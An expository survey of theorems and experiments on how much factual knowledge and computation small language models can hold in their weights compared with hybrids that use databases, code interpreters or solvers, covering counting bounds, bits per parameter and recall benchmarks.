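# Proved and measured gaps between small models and small models with external memory or symbolic tools

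## What is compared, and what counts as a separation

A language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Small models range from laboratory networks with a few thousand parameters to released products with about 8 billion, and they run on cheap hardware. Engineers have two main ways to improve a small model. They can train it to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation, or they can connect it to an external resource such as a searchable database, a code interpreter or a logic solver, which makes a hybrid system. Both theorems and experiments now address whether distillation alone can make a small model match a hybrid, and the answer depends heavily on the task.

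A small model with no outside help will probably be unable to recall a stranger's birth date or multiply two 40-digit numbers, but for unrelated reasons.

A system cannot work out a stranger's birthday from their name, however long it reasons. The date must be stored somewhere the system can read it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with some 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Size was hardly the obstacle, since a single date takes up almost no room in a model that large. Facts like this follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen one in training cannot infer it. Size starts to matter when a model must know the birthdays of a million strangers.

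Multiplication requires very little knowledge, only the table of single-digit products and the rule for carrying, but it takes a lot of computation. For two 40-digit numbers, the schoolbook method uses 1,600 single-digit products, and the fortieth digit of the answer, counting from the right, depends on 820 of them. Storing the answers instead is infeasible because there are nearly 10^80 pairs of 40-digit numbers.

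Small models that must answer immediately fail long before 40 digits. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models of roughly 0.8 to 3 billion parameters without letting them write out any working. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of two-digit by two-digit products right and 0.8% of three-digit by four-digit ones. Written working does not always solve the problem for very small networks. One network in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) had to compute 983 × 43 step by step. It wrote all six partial products correctly but got 43,992 when adding them, instead of 42,269. The format required it to add as many as nine numbers at once, and it scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication.

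### Terms

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, define a model's bit-size as its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. Bit-size is an upper limit on the model's capacity, the amount of arbitrary information its weights can hold. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each has a bit-size of 128 billion, or 16 gigabytes.

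Models read and write text in tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or digits. Llama 3 treats a number of up to three digits as one token, while the Qwen models treat each digit as a separate token, which is one reason their arithmetic is hard to compare. A forward pass is one run of the network over its input, and it produces one token. To produce the next token, the model adds the last one to its input and runs again. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A forward pass goes through each layer once, so the number of layers, or depth, limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, including its own output, and it serves as working memory. Chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and can read back as it goes. It gives the model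 extra forward passes and a place to keep intermediate results.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger model or system, the teacher. The student may learn from bare answers or from worked solutions. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) trains it on whole records of the teacher searching a text collection and running code. The resulting student is part of a hybrid, so distillation and outside help can be combined. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2026), the teacher writes its expertise into a library of instructions that the student looks up, and the student's weights never change. The distinction that matters is therefore between what is in the weights when a question arrives and what is outside them, whatever training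 came before.

Retrieval means fetching text or records from an external store and putting them into the model's input. A closed-book test allows no retrieval, while an oracle-retrieval test guarantees that the fetched text contains the answer. A symbolic solver is a program that solves formally stated problems by exact rules, such as a theorem prover or a planner. Solvers accept only their own input languages, so a model must first translate the problem from ordinary prose, a step called formalization.

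### What a separation is

A separation is a gap between two classes of systems. To state one, a researcher must specify the two classes, a family of tasks, and a budget, meaning a limit on parameters, working memory or steps. The separation holds if, for every task in the family, some system in the stronger class can do the task within the budget, but for at least one task, no system in the weaker class can.

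*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition of this type for facts. The tasks are all possible tables that assign a value, such as a birthplace or birth date, to each name. A class of models can learn the tables if, for each table, some setting of the weights reproduces it without error, regardless of how training would find those weights. The requirement is stricter for a model with a database, because a single setting of the weights must answer correctly from whichever table it can access. The definition is also strict for models without a tool, because they fail if there is even one table they cannot reproduce, including one nobody would want to store, and because 99% recall counts as failure.

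*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an equally clear separation for computation. It considers systems that read an input once from left to right and keep only a fixed amount of internal state. The task is to decide whether two n-bit strings are identical. Without a tool, a system needs at least 2^n internal states, or n bits of memory, because it must remember the whole first string until the second arrives. With an external tape that it can read and write, one fixed controller handles every n.

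Most separations in computing disappear if resources are unlimited. Li and Wang proved that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters at a fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, provided its context window is long enough. With a given window, it can compute exactly what a computer with memory proportional to that window can. But the simulation is slow. To imitate a machine that runs for t steps on s cells of memory, their construction writes on the order of t × s tokens, so a million steps on a thousand cells takes about a billion tokens. After this theorem, a claim that small models cannot compute some function is hard to sustain unless it specifies a window and a number of tokens, in which case it may well be true.

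Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object to reading such theorems as facts about deployed products. A deployed model has one fixed window, and in their view a proof that lengthens the window for longer inputs describes a family of different models. Li and Wang lengthen the window by changing only how token positions are encoded, which is about the smallest such change possible. The objection still holds for anyone who wants to know what a model on a phone will do, and it is a good reason to include the window explicitly in the budget.

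The comparison also needs a limit on steps. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) compares one model with and without a Python interpreter under a cap on tokens. The cap covers the prompt, the model's own writing and everything that passes to and from the tool. A strategy belongs to a model's "feasible support" if the model has some chance of carrying it out under the cap. Checking ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens as a program and at least ten million as written-out reasoning, so for any cap, a large enough problem pushes the written version over it. The argument assumes that written reasoning has to visit every case, so the gap closes when a formula gives the answer directly.

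### Three strengths of claim

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, list three possible reasons why a network's accuracy never improves during training. The network may have overfitted its training examples, the training procedure may have got stuck, or no setting of the weights may be able to do the task.

An impossibility claim means that no setting of the weights works. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove one for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. No one-layer transformer computes parity for strings of every length, while two layers are enough. For stored facts, the proof is a counting argument. If there are more possible tables of facts than settings of the weights, some tables cannot be stored. Distillation cannot get around an impossibility result, because even with a better teacher, training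 only chooses among settings that all fail. The parity theorem concerns unlimited lengths, however, and a wide enough one-layer network can still get short strings right.

A trainability claim is the weaker claim that some setting of the weights does the task but training does not find it. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the product of two four-digit numbers. A two-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy after training on worked solutions and then having the written steps removed a few at a time. With ordinary training on questions and answers alone, the same architecture stayed under 1%, as did a twelve-layer network. Ordinary training quickly taught the outer digits of the product but never the four middle digits, which depend on the most partial products. Adding a training signal that made the network track the running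 sum also solved the problem, without any written steps. A trainability claim therefore applies to a particular training method, and a better method can overturn it.

The weakest claim is that one trained model scored lower than another on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Scores describe only the particular models tested. In the multiplication test by Bolton and colleagues, the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model got 60.8% of the answers right and the 2-billion-parameter model got 56.4%, but this doesn't show that 2 billion parameters cannot do what 0.8 billion can. Benchmark gaps between distilled models and hybrids should be interpreted with the same caution, though a gap that recurs across model sizes, model families and tasks is good evidence about present practice.

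Such a gap is also hard to attribute to the tool unless both sides start from the same base model. Alkiek and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of parameters needed to reach a given benchmark score halves about every three and a half months. Google reported that the tiny Gemma 4 E2B performed close to the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model. If a hybrid built on this year's small model beats a distilled model from last year, the tool may have contributed nothing. Alkiek and colleagues run the same frozen models with and without retrieved text. They also include a control that inserts randomly chosen instructions, to check that a gain comes from relevant text and not just from more text.

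Kang and colleagues build all their students from the Qwen2.5 family and use a single 32-billion-parameter teacher. They also add retrieval to one version of the students that imitate worked solutions, because otherwise the comparison would mostly measure the benefit of access to Wikipedia. However, the full version of their tool-using student samples eight candidate actions at each of up to five steps, while the comparison students write a single answer. Part of any advantage may therefore come from the extra computation, which a step budget would have counted.

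### What counts toward the budget

Whether a separation exists can depend on whether the external store counts toward the system's size. The construction by Houliston and colleagues answers any query with a transformer of at most eight layers, whose size grows with the number of attributes but not the number of people. It does not count the size of the database, which needs bits for every fact just as weights do. In their experiments a birth date is one of 16,800 possible dates, or about 14 bits, so a million unrelated dates need at least 14 million bits (about 1.75 megabytes) wherever they are stored. A real database also has to store the names. The proof therefore shows that the facts must be stored outside the model if the model is to stay small, but it does not reduce the total storage.

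Zubić and colleagues are unusually careful to report the controller's internal memory separately from the size of its fixed rules, the cells it uses on the tape and the number of tool calls. They state that the tape relocates memory without eliminating it. They also prove a converse: if a tool has a finite number of internal states and exchanges only a finite set of commands and replies, the controller can do the tool's work itself by adding roughly the base-2 logarithm of that number in bits of memory. Replacing a tool with 1,024 states needs about 10 more bits. A separation based on a finite tool therefore vanishes once the system without the tool gets a slightly larger memory allowance.

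Where the bits are stored still matters, because some kinds of storage cost more than others. A 175-billion-parameter model fills more than 300 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors, as Alkiek and colleagues point out, while a table can sit on an ordinary disk until a query needs one of its rows. Lookups add delay, because a hybrid has to write a query, wait, and read the result, while a model that answers from its weights replies at once. Lin and Xu's token cap also doesn't limit the interpreter's running time, because a program that loops ten million times takes the same few dozen tokens as one that loops twice.

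A theorem can also be nearly empty if it doesn't count the tool's own computation. Cui and colleagues observe that if the software around a model can run Python programs, the whole system can compute anything computable, whatever model it contains. Results of this type assume that the hybrid uses its tool as well as possible. A real small model has to write the query or program itself, and before special training, most of Kang and colleagues' student models under 7 billion parameters could not do so reliably. They often produced code that was wrong or would not parse.

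## How many facts a given number of parameters can hold

When facts follow no pattern, the number of parameters a model needs to store them grows in proportion to the number of facts. Houliston and colleagues prove this with a counting argument.

### The counting argument

Their synthetic data give four facts about each person: birthplace, birth date, current address and occupation. These have 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values, so one person's record can take 7 × 16,800 × 213 × 100 forms, or about 2.5 billion. Specifying one takes log2(2.5 billion) ≈ 31.2 bits, of which the birth date accounts for about 14 and the birthplace for fewer than 3. Each additional person adds another 31.2 bits, so a table of 10,000 people, which holds 40,000 facts, takes about 312,000 bits.

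Now take a model with P parameters of b bits each. Its weights have at most 2^(bP) different settings. With any one setting the model gives one answer to each question, so each setting reproduces at most one table. A model that can learn every possible table therefore needs at least as many settings as there are tables:

2^(bP) ≥ 2^(31.2 × people), and hence P ≥ (31.2 × people) / b.

For other kinds of fact, 31.2 becomes the sum, over the attributes, of the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible values. The calculation does not count the names, because the question supplies them. The argument does not depend on the network's design.

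The theorem guarantees only that there is some table the model cannot reproduce, but the same count shows that a model k bits short can reproduce at most one table in 2^k. For example, there are 1,024 possible tables that record one yes-or-no fact about each of ten people. A model with nine bits has 512 settings, so it can reproduce at most half of them. For the 10,000 people, a model 1% too small is about 3,100 bits short, and the probability that it can hold a randomly chosen table is at most 1 in 2^3,100.

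### How many bits a parameter holds

Under the theorem, a 16-bit parameter can hold up to 16 bits of facts. Trained networks hold far less. The two most cited measurements are 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

The lower figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, and wrote the records as short biographies in varied wording. They trained GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models of many sizes from scratch on these biographies. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must be storing and divided that by its number of parameters. The result was close to 2 bits per parameter across sizes, shapes and architectures, as long as each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. It fell to 1 when each fact appeared 100 times. Rounding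 the trained weights to 8 bits each didn't reduce the figure, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. A standard compression method can use a language model's token probabilities to encode a string, and the code gets shorter as the model's predictions improve. If a trained model can encode a string in 4 bits, it must hold the other 700. They added up these savings over the whole training set and repeated the experiment with larger sets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits. The average over all model sizes was 3.51 bits per parameter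 at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, so doubling the precision added little capacity.

The tasks probably explain part of the difference between the two figures. Morris and colleagues repeat identical strings, while Allen-Zhu and Li vary the wording, so the models in their study have to pick the fact out of the sentence. Both figures measure what the models learned in training, and the weights might be able to hold more.

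Other set-ups give different constants. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels in a family of small transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B the adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter, but its true capacity may be higher because the largest data set gave the highest reading. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the usual range and estimates the size of undisclosed models from the facts they recall. That method belongs with the evidence on released models in the next section.

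One recent result seems at first to break the proportional rule. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a set of random facts without error. A transformer's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. Excluding the embedding table, which stores one such list for every token in the vocabulary, the largest of these networks had 4,617 parameters. It memorized about 700,000 bits of facts, or 152 bits per parameter, which is more than a 16-bit parameter can hold.

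The missing storage is in the embedding table. Each person or place in this experiment had its own token, so the table had more than 16,000 rows of 19 trainable numbers and made up 99% of the network. Counting every parameter, the six largest data sets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, and the figure was levelling off. The width grew logarithmically, but the total number of parameters still grew about as fast as the information. A released model has a fixed vocabulary and can't add a row for each new person. Basareh and colleagues did not test whether the logarithmic law holds for such a model.

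A theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato states that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about √N parameters are enough to memorize N labelled inputs. This is compatible with the counting bound only because the theorem lets the precision of the weights grow. A million arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so a thousand parameters would have to hold about a thousand bits each.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the weights of a multilayer perceptron, the part of a transformer layer where earlier research had located factual knowledge. With W weights, the resulting network stores on the order of W / log W facts. A fact with that many possible answers takes about log W bits, so each weight holds a roughly constant number of bits, and the number of facts grows as fast as the counting bound allows. An earlier explicit construction needed 10 to 104 times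 as many parameters to store the same number of facts.

Older estimates of the model size needed were much higher. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained networks of 20 million to 500 million parameters on a real table of company records. The number of facts a network could recall with 95% accuracy grew linearly with its size. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, levelling off at around 1,000. From similar runs on Wikidata, a public database of some 15 billion facts, they estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, to memorize all of it in 100 passes. That is 67 parameters per fact, or 133 bits at 2 bits per parameter, about four times what one of Houliston's complete personal records needs. The estimate therefore reflects the short training as much as the capacity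 of the weights, a criticism Basareh and colleagues also make.

### Ten thousand people

These estimates can be set against what Houliston and colleagues measured. They trained two-layer networks from scratch to recall the four facts about each person, and looked for the smallest network that got at least 95% right. Their results follow a line of 8.14 parameters per fact plus 5,171. For 10,000 people, or 40,000 facts, the different assumptions give:

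| Assumption | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter (the theoretical minimum at that precision) | 19,500 |
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 86,700 |
| 2 bits per parameter | 156,000 |
| Fitted line of Houliston and colleagues | 330,800 |

The real networks stored about 0.94 bits per parameter, so they needed about twice as many parameters as the 2-bit estimate and almost four times as many as the 3.6-bit estimate, even though they were allowed to get one answer in twenty wrong. Training length is a likely reason. The runs lasted at most 100,000 steps of 128 examples, so in a set of 40,000 facts each fact came up at most about 320 times. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1 bit per parameter at 100 appearances and needed 1,000 to reach 2. The networks also read and wrote text one character at a time and had to answer in full sentences, which uses up some of their parameters. The straight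 line is also an approximation, because for small data sets the number of parameters needed grew more slowly, roughly as a square root.

By the same arithmetic, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, enough for the records of about 500 million such people. No released model will come close, because its weights also have to handle grammar, code and everything else in the training text. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory left for random facts is orders of magnitude below the raw parameter count, because structured knowledge uses the same space and training methods discourage pure memorization.

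Allen-Zhu and Li measured one form of this crowding by mixing biographies with junk text, at a ratio of one useful token to seven useless ones. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, but with 1,000 appearances it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. Better data can therefore recover much of the lost capacity, though these models never stored more than 2 bits per parameter.

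### When the memory is too small

The counting bound concerns perfect recall only. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, work out how much error is unavoidable when a model's memory is too small. In their setting there are N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers. The model has seen the answers to M of them in training and has B bits in which to keep them. It must answer every question without looking anything up. Its error rate is then at least

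(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K).

The first part covers facts that the model has seen but stored too coarsely. B/M is the number of bits available per fact, and δ is the lowest error rate possible with that many bits. If the model has at least log2 K bits per fact, δ is zero. The second part covers facts the model has never seen. The model can only guess among K answers, so it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, and more memory does not reduce this part.

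The value of δ comes from the counting argument with an allowance for mistakes. The M facts can form K^M different tables. If the model may get a fraction D of its answers wrong, a single setting of its memory can serve for every table that differs from its answers in at most that fraction of places. To count those tables, choose which answers are wrong and then which of the K − 1 other values is the true one. There are about 2^(M × [h(D) + D log2(K − 1)]) of them, where h(D) = −D log2 D − (1 − D) log2(1 − D). Dividing the total number of tables by this number gives the number of memory settings the model needs. In bits per fact, that is

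log2 K − h(D) − D log2(K − 1).

Suppose each fact has 100 equally likely values and the model has 3 bits to store each fact. Perfect recall would take 6.64 bits per fact. At an error rate D of 40%, h(D) is 0.97 and D log2 99 is 2.65, so the model needs 6.64 − 0.97 − 2.65 = 3.02 bits. At 40.3% it needs 3.00. So even an ideal model that has seen every fact gets about 40% of them wrong.

A model that used its 3 bits per fact in the obvious way, storing 45% of the facts perfectly and guessing the rest, would be wrong 54% of the time. Reaching the minimum error rate of 40% requires a code that compresses all the facts jointly. Wang and colleagues show that such codes exist when the number of facts is large, but there is no evidence that ordinary training finds them, so a real network's error rate should be above 40%.

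Now suppose the model has seen only half of the possible facts, still with 3 bits for each one seen. The error floor is 40% on the facts it has seen and 99% on the rest, or about 70% over all questions. Extra memory could lower the overall floor to 49.5% but no further. Training on the other half of the facts in the same amount of memory would leave 1.5 bits per fact and lower the overall floor to 63%. But if the model treats all facts alike, the floor on the facts it had already seen would rise from 40% to 63%.

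An 8-billion-parameter model with a capacity of 16 billion bits has slightly more than one bit for each of the 15 billion facts in Wikidata. If a typical fact had 100 equally likely values, the model would get at least 71% of the facts wrong, even if it used its entire capacity to store them.

Wang and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real models. They trained adapters on Qwen3-8B to associate invented names with random digits, so a pure guess is wrong 90% of the time. With their smallest adapter, the error on training names rose from 5% for 512 facts to 70% for 8,192. With an adapter 16 times as large, the error at 8,192 facts was 10.5%. Across their tests, the error on names outside the training set stayed close to 90%.

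This matches the pattern the theory predicts, but lack of room is probably not the cause. The 8,192 digits contain about 27,000 bits, while even the smallest adapter on a model of this size has about 3 million weights, which at 2 bits per weight could hold some 200 times as much. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training, so the adapters most likely failed because training was too short for them to learn the facts. Wang and colleagues treat adapter size only as a stand-in for memory, and their theorem does not depend on these experiments.

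### Facts that depend on one another

All of this assumes that facts are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another. Real facts are often related, and Houliston and colleagues tested how this changes the number of parameters needed. They assigned some people's attributes by family name and the rest at random, varying the share assigned by family name from none to all. When all were assigned by family name, relatives shared a birthplace, an address and an occupation. As the share rose, the networks needed fewer parameters to reach 95% recall, both with 4,000 facts and with 32,000.

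As a rough example, suppose the 10,000 people belong to families of four. Each person needs 14 bits for a birth date, but four people share the 17.2 bits for birthplace, address and occupation. The average falls from 31.2 bits per person to about 18.3, and the estimate at 2 bits per parameter drops from 156,000 parameters to about 92,000. The counting bound still holds, because fewer tables are possible and the model needs fewer settings to cover them. Houliston and colleagues conclude that parameters grow linearly with the number of "effective facts", meaning those the patterns don't already determine.

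Redundancy among facts saves capacity only if training finds the pattern. Lu and colleagues tested three kinds of redundancy on company records. Their models used less capacity to store a company's type and its type code, which go together, than to store two unrelated attributes. But learning both that a company has a certain registration number and that the number belongs to that company took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. The difference between two companies' longitudes also took as much capacity as a new fact, even when the model had learned both longitudes.

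Basareh and colleagues got a more favourable result by tuning the training more thoroughly. One of their data sets contained symmetric relations (if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling), and another contained two-step relations (a grandmother is the mother of a parent). When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, networks needed the same width for these facts as for random ones. When they also tuned the learning-rate schedule and a penalty on large weights, the structured facts needed narrower networks than random ones at every size from 360 facts upward. Lu's negative result may therefore be partly due to how the models were trained. Basareh's networks were tiny and their facts were bare triples of tokens, so it is uncertain how much of the saving carries over to ordinary text.

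Patterns also weaken the claim that a model can only guess at facts it has never seen. Lu and colleagues found that their models answered some unseen questions correctly, and that the success rate depended on the kind of fact. One would expect this with company records, since a name ending in "Co., Ltd." shows the company's legal form but not its founding date.

### Stored or computed

A model may not need to store an answer that follows entirely from a rule. Morris and colleagues use the example of 2^100, a number with 31 digits. Storing it as an arbitrary string of digits would take about 103 bits, but a model that can multiply doesn't need to store it. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the model memorized it. To account for this, they compare the trained model with a reference model of the same kind of data, and count as memorized only what the trained model encodes in fewer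 bits than the reference does.

A model can store multiplication in its weights as a list of separate facts or as a rule. There are 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, and as unrelated facts they would take about 107,000 bits, or some 54,000 parameters at 2 bits each. Even a small language model has room for that, so good performance on two-digit products doesn't show whether the model memorized them or computes them. For four-digit numbers there are 81 million products, and storing them would take about a billion parameters, or half that if the model exploits the fact that a × b equals b × a. For five-digit numbers it would take more than 100 billion. The rule for multiplying stays the same size however long the numbers are. Beyond about four digits, a small model has to compute the product or get it from an external source.

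A model can't derive most of a phone directory from other facts. Storing seven-digit numbers for a million subscribers in one area code takes about 23 bits per number, or 23 million bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, that is nearly 12 million parameters. If the first three digits depend on the neighbourhood and the model knows each subscriber's address, the requirement falls to about 13 bits per number. The last four digits are arbitrary, so the model has to store them. One city's directory would take up a tiny share of an 8-billion-parameter model, but numbers for 8 billion people would need more than 90 billion parameters. A model that can query a database doesn't face this limit, as a later section explains.

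The longitude experiment falls between these two cases. A thousand companies have a thousand longitudes and 499,500 differences between them. The differences can be computed by subtraction, so in principle they need no extra storage, but Lu's models stored them as separate facts. A network saves storage on a derivable fact only if it computes that fact when it answers.

Mathematical theorems are harder to classify, and Houliston and colleagues leave open whether to call them facts or consequences of the axioms. A theorem's statement might take a few hundred bits to store, while its derivation might run to thousands of steps. Storing the statement therefore uses more parameters but fewer steps than deriving it each time. The better choice depends on how often the theorem comes up and how many steps the model can take.

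## Whether newer training methods let small models store more facts

A weight can hold only a few bits, but better training might use more of that capacity, and small models have improved quickly in other ways. The best model that runs on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 points on a general capability index in 24 months, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. If the number of facts small models can store were growing at a similar pace, a user who needs an external database today might not need one in a year or two.

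### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the general improvement using capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's score, divided by the number the given model has. A 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. To build the reference curve, they trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted how prediction error falls with size and training data. They then used larger public models to convert prediction error into benchmark scores.

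Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM matched Mistral 7B four months after Mistral's release, with about 35% of the parameters. Of the five benchmarks used to measure the trend, two test coding, one tests mathematics and one tests logical reasoning. The fifth, MMLU, tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, mostly on material that many textbooks cover. The trend is therefore weak evidence about how well small models store obscure facts.

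### Recall by size and by date

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, directly tested language models' knowledge of obscure facts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which he published in April 2026 and later revised. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of increasing difficulty, with 200 in each. The questions range from the capital of Norway (tier 1) to the founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine (tier 5) and the river that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into (tier 7). GPT-5 generated most of the easy questions. The hard ones come from Wikidata and databases of computer science researchers, because a language model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know.

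Each question's tier depends on which of six "landmark" models could answer it. They run from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, through models of 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is secret. A tier 4 question, for instance, is one that the 235-billion-parameter model answered and the 32-billion-parameter model did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six could answer.

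Li removed questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as the systematic names of chemical elements. He also dropped the roughly 15% of candidates that a smaller landmark model answered and a larger one missed, because he considered them probably ambiguous. He left out researchers with very common names, and AI researchers, who are over-represented in training data. A later audit flagged another 89 questions, mostly because two people or places shared a name, and removing them left 1,311.

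A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, and a wrong answer costs no more than a refusal. On 93 open models with 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters, the scores fit a straight line against the logarithm of size:

score ≈ 24.2% + 15.9% × log10(billions of parameters).

R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, is 0.91. The line predicts 38.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.2%. The averages hide a sharp difference between common and rare facts:

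| Accuracy (%) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 99 | 84 | 71 | 30 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 (671B) | 99 | 99 | 96 | 89 | 64 | 23 |

On the first two tiers, an 8-billion-parameter model does almost as well as one 84 times its size. The smaller model starts to fall behind at tier 3, where the questions are not especially obscure. One asks for the year of the Battle of Hastings.

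To look for improvement over time, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted their scores to size and release date together. In this fit, doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points. If the Densing Law applied to these facts, a model of fixed size would improve as though it doubled in size every 3.5 months, or 1.29 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to +0.33). Over the whole period, that adds up to about 4 points at a fixed size, compared with the roughly 42 the law predicts.

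The interval rules out the Densing rate but not slow progress. At its upper end, the number of facts a model of a given size can recall would grow as if its parameters doubled about every 14 months.

Individual small models show the same pattern. Mistral 7B, the oldest model in the sample, scored 37.6%. At the Densing rate, a model with 0.8 billion parameters should have matched that score within a year, but Qwen3.5 0.8B, released more than two years later, scored 14.1%. Among models of about 3 billion parameters, Ministral 3B scored highest, at 36.5%.

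The same kind of fit on scores that developers publish for other benchmarks shows a split between reasoning and recall:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | Monthly gain at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science problems | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder academic multiple choice | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | academic multiple choice | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

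SimpleQA is useful because Li had no part in choosing its questions. But ten models is a small sample, and developers rarely report SimpleQA scores for small models.

### Which parameters count

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's sample, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%.

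The counting argument suggests why, because it applies to all of a model's weights, including those that are idle for a given token. An expert that is idle during a question about Norway still holds whatever training stored in it, and the router can use it for the next question. A mixture-of-experts model that needs as little computation per token as a small model is therefore not small in its capacity to store facts.

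The evidence is weaker than the two percentages suggest. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC, re-ran the first version of Li's analysis. It notes that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a narrow range that leaves little variation to explain. Estimates of the size of a model left out of the fit were typically off by a factor of 1.69 using active parameters and 1.49 using total parameters, a much smaller difference than the one between the two percentages.

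### Size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured recall differently, by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from education, with nearly 6 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The automated service SourceVerify checked whether each of the 8,913 references existed and had the right title, authors, year and venue. Each topic's score, from 0 to 1, combines accuracy with relevance.

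For the 16 models without experts, the scores fit

score = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. S stands in for how often the topic appears in training data, which outsiders can't see. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives 0.12 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.37 for an 80-billion-parameter one. Ten times as many parameters help as much as about 1,600 times as many publications.

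R² is 0.599, lower than Li's 0.91, partly because each data point is one model's result on one topic rather than the model's overall average. Model size alone accounts for 42% of the variation, and topic frequency accounts for another 18%.

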